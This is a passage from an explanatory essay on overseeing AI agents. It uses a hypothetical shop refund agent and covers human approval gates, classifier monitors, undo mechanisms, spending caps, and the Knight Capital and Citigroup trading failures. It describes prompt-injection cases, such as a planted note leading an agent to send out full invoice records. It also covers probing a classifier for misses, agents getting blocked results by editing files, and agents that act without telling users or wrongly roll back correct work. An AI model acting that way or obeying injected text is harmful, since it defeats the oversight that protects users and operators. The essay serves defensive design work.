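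Judging a refund is different from finding a knife in an X-ray, so the 30% figure should not be applied to the shop. The direction of the effect is still informative, because dangerous requests may well be rarer than one in 100, and an approver has the same incentive as a baggage screener to settle on the answer that is nearly always right.

*Habituation* is a separate problem. People who see many similar warnings stop reading them, even when some are about real dangers. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that users accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Doctors override a large share of the drug-interaction alerts from prescribing software, often correctly, because many don't matter for the patient in front of them. In 2022 a Citigroup trader who was used to harmless warnings dismissed a long list of them before selling a large quantity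 of shares by mistake.

### What the approver can tell from the prompt

An approver who reads every word may still be unable to recognise the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project called the Makefile determines what this command deletes. The approver sees the same command whether it will delete only the old build files or also the source code and its history.

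The danger in a request can also come from earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note then leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv and ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request would make a reviewer suspicious.

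In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers per kind.

| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restrictions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
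| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary may also have helped, but with so few volunteers the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad requests, and they had an advantage over real approvers because every second request was bad.

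In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant on everyday tasks such as travel and e-mail. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these unrequested actions. They approved 88% of its calls to the airport but only 21% of its public posts about the trip. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a user may welcome a call they didn't ask for, but about a third of these people also let the assistant read their private messages.

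People do no better when the agent itself is working against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic jobs with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. These participants weren't answering approval prompts, so the result applies to the shop mainly when an employee relies on the agent's account of a case.

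Suppose a shop's AI agent needs a person to approve each refund. If the approval request reads "Refund £180 on order 4471, arrived broken" and the model wrote the reason, an attacker who steers the model can choose the words the approver reads. The shop should have ordinary code fill in the request from its own records, including the price, any earlier refunds and whether the warehouse has scanned a return. The customer's message can appear beside these details, marked as the customer's claim.

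### One dangerous request in 1,000

Suppose the shop sends 1,000 requests a day to its approvers and one of them is dangerous. If the approvers catch a share *c* of the dangerous requests, the number they approve in a year is

365 × (1 − *c*)

The rates below come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the range.

| Approver | Share caught | Dangerous requests approved in a year |
|---|---|---|
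| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 347 |
| Anthropic's testers on average | 13.6% | 315 |
| Hossain's volunteers, short description | 45% | 201 |
| Hossain's volunteers, summary of the effect | 75.8% | 88 |
| Anthropic's classifier on planted commands | 89% | 40 |

The staff would have to catch 99.7% of dangerous requests to approve no more than one a year, and no group in these studies came close to that rate.

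Better prompts also take longer to review. At 16.3 seconds each, 1,000 short prompts take about four and a half hours of an approver's day. At 33.2 seconds each, 1,000 prompts with a summary take more than nine hours. The shop would then be paying for more than one full-time approver to refuse one request in every 1,000.

An approval gate is weaker against an attacker who can try again. If approvers catch 90% of bad requests and an attacker makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A refusal should therefore trigger further checks, such as sending all of that customer's later claims to a human investigator.

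### Which remedies work

Yan provides some evidence that asking people for approval less often doesn't lead them to reject more unrequested actions. In one version of the experiment, a model handled the safe actions, so people saw only 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who saw all 18 prompts. In another version, people first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw.

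The comparison with the rule-setters isn't fully fair, because choosing "never" had already removed some actions and Yan recruited extra people for that group later. The experiment also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue that fewer prompts should prevent. It does suggest that people who choose "ask" often haven't decided what they will answer. The shop should cut the number of gates anyway, by replacing them with limits that need no decision. If the payment system guarantees that a £20 refund goes to the card that paid and fits within the daily total, an employee adds little by approving it.

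Having people approve plans instead of single steps limits the agent only if software then holds it to the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does. People approve a plan before the agent has read the material that might mislead it. In the auditor example, the plan would have said "send summary totals to the auditor", which is exactly what the user wanted. Reviewing plans still looks promising, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, and people seem to engage more with a decision that affects the whole job.

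People reviewing finished work can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

A forced delay before the approval button works may not help people who click too fast. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and his colleagues tried in search tasks. Making people answer more slowly didn't improve detection, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also led to more false alarms.

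Two approvers who decide separately should do better than two people sharing a screen, but less well than the shop might hope. If each caught 13.6% and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. They would catch fewer if both read the same uninformative prompt, or if the second knew that the first had approved. The shop would get more from giving the second person different evidence. One employee could read the customer's complaint while another, in the warehouse, checks that the returned camera is in its box. If the form asks for the camera's serial number, the warehouse employee can't complete the check just by clicking.

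Li and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about warnings. Effective warnings interrupted people and made it easy to check whether the danger was real. Warnings that merely appeared on the screen often increased trust in the agent, because they made the system look transparent.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

The shop can plant bad requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many its employees refuse. Airports and screening programmes have used similar tests, with mixed results in reducing missed targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tested another version, calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn. In a safety case, planted requests are mainly useful for measuring how often employees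 catch bad requests.

Suppose the approvers refuse all *n* planted requests. If their true catch rate were only 95%, this would happen with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one in twenty at *n* = 59. Ruling out a rate of 99% in the same way takes 299 refusals in a row. If one request in every 100 is planted, a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day gets 10 results a day and reaches 59 in six days. These results measure the team's average, in which one careless employee may not be noticeable. If five employees share the work, it takes about a month to learn the same about each of them.

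The planted requests have to look like real attacks, or employees will learn to recognise the tests. Testing should also be ongoing, because planted requests make bad requests more common and people may be more alert while they expect them. A rate measured during a two-week exercise is therefore a poor predictor of the rate the following month. As in Anthropic's study, approving a planted request must not trigger any harmful action.

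The shop can then replace "a person approves every large refund" with a claim that readers can check, such as "in September, approvers refused 291 of 300 planted bad refunds". This is useful evidence but, like a behavioural test of a model, it can't support a claim about every possible request.

### When a classifier does the approving

On Anthropic's numbers, the shop might reasonably prefer a classifier to a tired employee. The classifier's catch rate in the tester study stayed flat however long the session ran. It also rarely interrupted ordinary work, wrongly blocking 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, according to the company. If the shop uses a classifier, its safety case depends on the behaviour of a second model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if such a model misses little, someone can search for what it misses and get through.

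The safety company Apollo Research carried out such a search for Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Improvements to a trained model commonly fix some failures and introduce others. With a rule such as "no refund above the price", an engineer can check that a change hasn't reopened any old case.

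The miss rate also depends heavily on the work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the scope wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, so 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. When a command wasn't available, the agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions that the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

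Like a person, the classifier can judge only what it is shown. It doesn't see the results that tools return, so instructions hidden in those results don't reach it. Wu and colleagues compared it with their own system, which first runs each command in a sandbox and shows a model what changed. They used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files. The files were lost in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 7.8% with the sandboxed trial. Their version of auto mode used a different company's model as the classifier, so the 62.7% figure may not apply to Anthropic's product. The same approving model was far more accurate when it saw a command's effects. In matching tasks where the tool was harmless, it blocked 61.8% when it couldn't see the effects and 1.0% when it could.

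A classifier can also select which requests a person reviews. In the shop's 1,000 requests, a classifier with Anthropic's published error rates would flag about four harmless ones and, five times out of six, the dangerous one. If an employee reviewed only the flagged requests, about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. That should help, based on the evidence about rare targets. However, Yan's participants didn't become more careful when a model had filtered their prompts, and nobody would review the dangerous requests that the classifier missed.

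Some of auto mode's rules sound absolute but still depend on a model's judgement. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve a "hard deny", such as sending private data outside, but a model decides whether a particular upload counts as one. A network rule that blocks all uploads except to one address needs no such judgement. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems in person. This advice is compatible with the tester study if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate.

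### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

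The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. There, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already need safety approval. Paying refunds isn't on the list, so the shop's agent is almost certainly outside Article 14.

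Article 14 requires a covered company to give its overseers a real opportunity to recognise a bad output and refuse it, so just adding an approval button isn't enough. But it doesn't set a minimum share of bad outputs that overseers must catch. A company could therefore comply and still not know how many dangerous requests its overseers approve.

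## Can an agent be confined to actions that can be undone?

Since approvers miss bad requests, some designers prefer to let the agent act and correct its mistakes afterwards. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "post-facto validation" and argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. An employee may not know what a script will do to the shop's price list, but can see afterwards that every kettle now costs £3. If the agent could take only actions that the shop can undo, its mistakes would be a nuisance but not permanent.

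### Four conditions for undoing an action

Having an undo command isn't enough. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly:

- somebody has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is acting can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A safety case also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If an action can be undone for a time *W*, and people take a time *D* to notice the mistake and react, the shop can undo the action only if *D* < *W*. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its April incidents, which is longer than many companies keep backups. People who lose something usually complain quickly, but a customer who receives £30 they weren't owed may never mention it.

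An agent may be more willing to act on incomplete information when the action can be undone, and it may not tell the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had received incomplete information from a tool. In one setting, four of 13 agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of those runs.

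Whether a call can be undone can depend on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor. Knowing only that an agent has permission to "close tab" is therefore not enough to tell whether it might destroy somebody's draft.

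### Railway's 48 hours

Until late April 2026, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they deleted it through the dashboard, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once, which is how PocketOS lost its database. A Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* that the company queued dashboard deletions and e-mailed the customer a restoration link. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, confirmed that both routes now allow 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the volume's backups too.

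This is an improvement, and it doesn't depend on any model. But a 48-hour window that starts at six on a Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before a shop that closes at weekends reopens. The person who notices the mistake must also know how to reverse it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer describes accidentally deleting a development database in July 2026. The customer noticed within the 48 hours and tried to reattach the volume, but Railway had frozen it, and the data was lost. Railway's support bot replied that the correct way to restore the volume was through the link e-mailed to the workspace's administrators. Rehearsing a restoration once on an unneeded volume would have revealed this.

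### Snapshots, delays and staging

A *snapshot* is a stored copy of a system's state at one moment, and *version control* keeps a series of such copies with a record of each change. Restoring a snapshot can undo a mistake, but it also loses any changes made since the snapshot, so restoring a daily backup can lose up to a day's work. Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. The copies need to be stored where the agent has no permission to delete them.

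Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, and sometimes a colleague's edit followed. They then tried to remove only the agent's change. They used four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restoring the whole file | Merging the old and new text |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 |
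| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Removes only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file for a person to sort out, 4 of 4 |

They found the same problem in a database. When they undid the creation of a table by deleting it, they also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that only compares the restored state with the original would count this as a success.

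*Delayed deletion* hides an item immediately and destroys it later. It doesn't guarantee that deletions can be undone if the agent can cut the delay short. For example, Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days unless a user empties it sooner. An agent that can both delete projects and empty the trash can destroy a project in two calls.

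*Staging* prepares a change without putting it into effect. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows the differences, but the changes take effect only when somebody deploys them. A database can similarly group changes into a *transaction*, which it either makes permanent together (a *commit*) or discards together (a *rollback*). A rollback only works before the commit. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before returning its result, so a later rollback had nothing to discard.

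### Compensating actions

The shop can't take a snapshot of a bank or a courier. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long jobs that a database can't sensibly hold open as one transaction. The designer splits the job into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits separately, and gives each step that might need undoing a *compensating action* *C*ᵢ. The system then carries out either the whole job,

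*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or the first *j* steps followed by their compensations in reverse order:

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

To replace a broken kettle, the shop might reserve a new one, book a courier and e-mail the customer. If the courier booking fails, the system releases the reserved kettle. The e-mail should come last, because the shop can compensate for it only by sending another.

Compensating for an action may not fully restore the earlier state. While the kettle was reserved, another customer may have seen "out of stock" and bought one elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates compensable actions from reversible ones, which have an exact inverse.

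A compensating action also needs its own permission, which may be more dangerous than the original one. To take back a mistaken refund, for example, the agent would need permission to charge customers' cards, which would give it a way to take their money.

### GoEX and its successors

In 2024, Patil and colleagues built GoEX, an early attempt to give language-model agents a general way to undo their actions. For a call to an outside service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked so that the model is wrong "at most once" for each kind of call. For files and databases, GoEX can first test a proposed undo by running the action and the undo in an isolated container and comparing the result with the starting state.

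The model may write both the undo and the test, so one misunderstanding can make both wrong. A permission argument can rely only on GoEX's stricter options, in which developers supply the table or the system uses version control and database transactions. For actions with no undo, such as sending an e-mail, Patil and colleagues fall back on "damage confinement", which mostly means withholding permissions. They also count deleting a sent Slack message as an undo, though someone may already have read it.

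Several later systems adapted sagas and snapshots:

- *SagaLLM* (2025) has a model write the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse if the job fails, according to *POLAR* (2026).
- *STRATUS* has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverts them.
- POLAR itself looks for a sequence of reverse actions before a call and rejects the call if it isn't reversible enough.
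- *Planarian* combines local snapshots with recorded compensations for remote changes, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it depends on those compensations existing and succeeding.
- *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so the agent can use what it learned from them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that restoring a snapshot of an agent can repeat outside actions unless the system records which have already taken effect. If the refund agent pays £30 on a £200 order and its machine then restores a snapshot from before the payment, the agent may pay another £30. The shop's price limit wouldn't stop the second payment, because the £60 total is still less than £200.

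Measured recovery rates are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers often claim recoverability but rarely demonstrate it. The largest relevant test, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), measures recovery from faults, not the undoing of mistakes, despite its name. In the main experiment, a remote service carried out an action but the confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. On tasks they could otherwise complete, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried the call, it duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials.

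Two newer commercial models also recovered only 21.5% of the time with simple retries. Their rate rose to 97.2% when every service refused duplicate requests. Most of that gain came from changing the services rather than the models, which fits an argument based on permissions. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of the comparison because nobody can snapshot a remote payment service and their set-up had no registered reverse actions.

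Undo tools can also do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that rolled back or deleted correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. In tests with two models, blocking such rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed again cut the over-correction by about 72%. The shop would do better to give the undo permission to an employee than to the agent.

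### How common are final actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' agents. It gives an e-mail to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation around it. Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

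The figure is a share of calls, not of jobs. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it does anything final. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one such call with probability

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Real calls aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into sessions, so it couldn't detect a series of reversible calls with an irreversible result, and it couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. For the refund agent, 0.8% is far too low. Handling one claim takes a lookup, a refund and a reply, and both the refund and the reply can be impossible to undo.

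Counting tools instead of calls gives a very different result. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 tool servers and judged that 333 changed nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 (15%) exactly restorable. The labels are drafts written with AI help. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than first labelled. A developer who kept only tools whose effects can be undone would lose most of the tools that change anything.

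Saving copies first may not make many more actions reversible. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs against a rule requiring approval for actions that were hard to undo. The rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Treating actions as reversible when a copy had been saved eliminated one of those requests, though the simulation saved copies only for additions to files.

### What has no way back

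Disclosure is final because nobody can make a person forget an address. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to an outsider in their irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Someone who has read a message may also have acted on it. If a recipient has withdrawn money, the sender can recover it only if the recipient cooperates or a court makes them return it. Physical effects include a parcel leaving the warehouse or a machine cutting the wrong part. Lost time can't be recovered either, such as the Saturday that PocketOS's customers spent rebuilding their bookings.

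A series of steps can also become permanent as a whole even if each one can be undone when the agent takes it. If the shop's system keeps only the last ten versions of each product page, an agent that saves eleven harmless edits to one page has erased the original. Time limits on undoing create a similar problem. If every step can be undone for the same length of time, the shop can reverse the whole job only until the limit for the first step passes. With a limit of 48 hours and a job that takes three days, the first step becomes permanent before the agent has finished.

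People may also be unable to undo actions fast enough. An employee who needs a minute to cancel one refund would need more than eight hours to cancel 500. A single irreversible step can also make the steps around it harder to correct. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can determine which later corrections are available. For example, if the agent has told a customer that a refund is coming, cancelling the refund breaks a promise.

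### The refund agent's tools

The shop can't confine its agent to actions that can be undone and still have it answer customers, but it can delay the irreversible ones. The payment system would hold each accepted refund until ten o'clock on the next working day. The mail server would hold the reply until the refund had gone out, so no customer would hear about a refund that an employee might still cancel.

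| Tool | Without a delay | With a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read e-mail | Changes nothing | No delay needed |
| Look up an order | Changes nothing | No delay needed |
| Issue a refund | Final once the customer has the money | Staff can cancel until ten o'clock |
| Send a reply | Final once the customer reads it | Staff can cancel until it goes out |

An approval gate holds a refund until someone approves it, while a delay lets it go out after a set time even if nobody has looked at it. With a delay, staff don't have to answer the thousand prompts a day, and they can review a whole day's refunds together, where fifty claims from one new e-mail address would stand out.

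The remaining claim is fairly narrow: whatever the model writes, no refund leaves the shop's account before ten o'clock on the next working day, and an employee can cancel any refund until then. To support the claim, the shop has to show that only the payment system can release a refund, that the agent can't alter the queue or the clock, and that one command cancels everything in the queue. A "release now" button for impatient customers would defeat the claim if the agent could press it. The claim doesn't cover whether anyone looks at the queue before ten, but the shop could use planted refunds to measure that too.

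## Do spending caps and rate limits bound the worst case?

If nobody looks at the queue before ten o'clock, every refund in it goes out. The shop's loss then depends on the total value of refunds the queue can hold, which the shop can cap in advance. This cap works even if nobody can tell the good refunds from the bad ones.

Let *h* be the most harm that one action can do, *r* the most actions the agent can take in an hour, and *t* the number of hours until somebody stops it. Let *C* be a cap on the total. Then

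loss ≤ min(*h* × *r* × *t*, *C*)

Suppose the payment system allows at most £100 per refund and 40 refunds an hour, and the agent runs unattended for eight hours. Without a cap on the total, the most it can pay out is

£100 × 40 × 8 = £32,000

If the shop lowers its daily cap from £5,000 to £2,000, the agent can pay out at most £2,000 a day. If the shop runs three copies of the agent, each with its own £2,000 cap, together they can pay out up to £6,000 a day.

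A rate limit bounds the loss only if somebody eventually stops the agent. At £4,000 an hour, an agent that nobody checks for a 60-hour weekend could pay out £240,000. A daily cap of £2,000 limits each day's loss even if nobody acts that day, but it resets at midnight. An agent running from ten at night until six in the morning could therefore pay out £2,000 before midnight and £2,000 after it. A cap on any 24 consecutive hours prevents this. Even then, an attacker could take £60,000 over 30 days, so somebody still has to check the accounts.

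Genuine refunds count towards the cap too. If customers are normally owed £1,500 a day, a £2,000 cap will delay some refunds after a bad batch of kettles. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose, leaving genuine customers to wait.

### What brokers must check before a trade

Stock trading is a useful precedent because programs have long placed orders there faster than people can check them. Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks by the broker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in November 2010 to end this "unfiltered" or "naked" access, according to its guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*.

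The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set limits in advance on each customer's total exposure and on its own. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the checks to be automatic, to happen before an order reaches the market, and to count orders when the broker enters them. One commenter suggested counting only completed trades and blocking new orders once those exceeded the limit, but the SEC thought exposure could build up too quickly for that. The SEC let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to go through, if they kept checking the accuracy of the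 model used to calculate the discount.

Only the broker may adjust the financial limits. The SEC objected that a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". An agent that can raise its own spending cap is also policing itself.

The SEC also explained how to divide a limit safely. A broker with a $1,000,000 limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges may allow $200,000 on each. It may not raise the limit on one exchange when the customer leaves another's unused, because the customer could still use both. SEC staff later wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker should be ready to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure. The shop's safety case could justify its £2,000 cap in the same way, using a year of genuine refund totals.

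A limit on an order's total value misses some errors. In one of the SEC's examples, somebody enters an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so only a price check would catch the mistake.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

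Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code was supposed to keep sending small orders until a counter showed it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code, which reused the setting that had once switched on the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

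When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code without a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

The account where these trades accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw the position growing as the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

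The $2 million limit therefore did not reduce the loss, which depended on how fast the router traded and how long people took to stop it. Staff accidentally made the router trade faster by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about an error involving the old code, but staff didn't usually review such messages.

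Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The shop would make the same mistake if it displayed a refund cap on a dashboard but the payment system didn't enforce it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup had limits that could stop an order and warnings that a trader could dismiss. Both applied to the same mistake on 2 May 2022. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the bank's London trading company a total of about £61.6 million.

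According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown this value, but a price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

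A box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as *hard blocks*, which a trader couldn't override. The other 646 were *soft blocks*, which the trader overrode with one click, without scrolling through the list. A last confirmation box showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

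| What happened to the basket | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended part of it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed open until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

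The soft blocks stopped no orders because, like an approval prompt, they depended on the trader's attention. One warned that the basket's total exceeded $100 million but couldn't show the total without the price feed. The hard blocks stopped every order above their thresholds, regardless of what the trader clicked. The comparison is imperfect because the hard blocks dealt with the largest orders and left the smaller ones to the soft blocks. But the trader also accepted the final box, which did show the total.

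The hard blocks still let $196 billion through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit on value was $2 billion per stock, and for 349 stocks that allows

349 × $2 billion = $698 billion

which is more than the entire mistaken basket. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had added it in London. Citigroup did so within two weeks. Even that limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would stop an enormous mistake but not a $500 million one.

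Citigroup's trading system divided each order into pieces to sell over the day, which acted as a rate limit. The loss would probably have been much larger if the system had tried to sell everything at once. It sold about $100 million a minute for 14 minutes, until the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order. A team covering for absent colleagues hadn't escalated 284 alerts about the size of the orders. Another team sent an e-mail about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

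A separate control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it again until after the incident. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

These two cases show which kinds of limit kept working when people made mistakes. Regulators investigate failures, so we can't tell from these cases how often similar limits have stopped an error without anyone writing about it.

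### How agents' spending is limited now

Payment companies are building similar limits for agents that shop for people. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* reports that work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site, reports that the alliance also received Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related scheme, in May 2026.

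AP2 uses signed records called *mandates*. In one example, a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves these conditions on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then finds tickets, signs the purchase with its own key, and sends it with the user's mandate. The merchant and the payment provider must use ordinary code to check the purchase against the conditions. AP2's *Agent Authorization* argues that even well-behaved agents need tighter constraints than people, because agents' behaviour is less predictable.

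AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set on payment, including a range for the amount, a list of permitted merchants, and a total budget for a mandate the agent may use more than once. Software can check the range from a single payment, but to enforce the budget it needs a running total, like the one the shop's payment system keeps for refunds.

AP2 is weaker here because it relies on the agent to comply. To prevent one mandate from being used for several purchases, the specification instructs the agent not to present it again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Yet AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker. If an agent could present a $1,000 mandate to three payment providers that kept no common record, it might spend $3,000. Some software for checking mandates can't yet prevent this. Farigate's software, for example, records the budget as evidence, but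 the company still lists enforcing it as future work.

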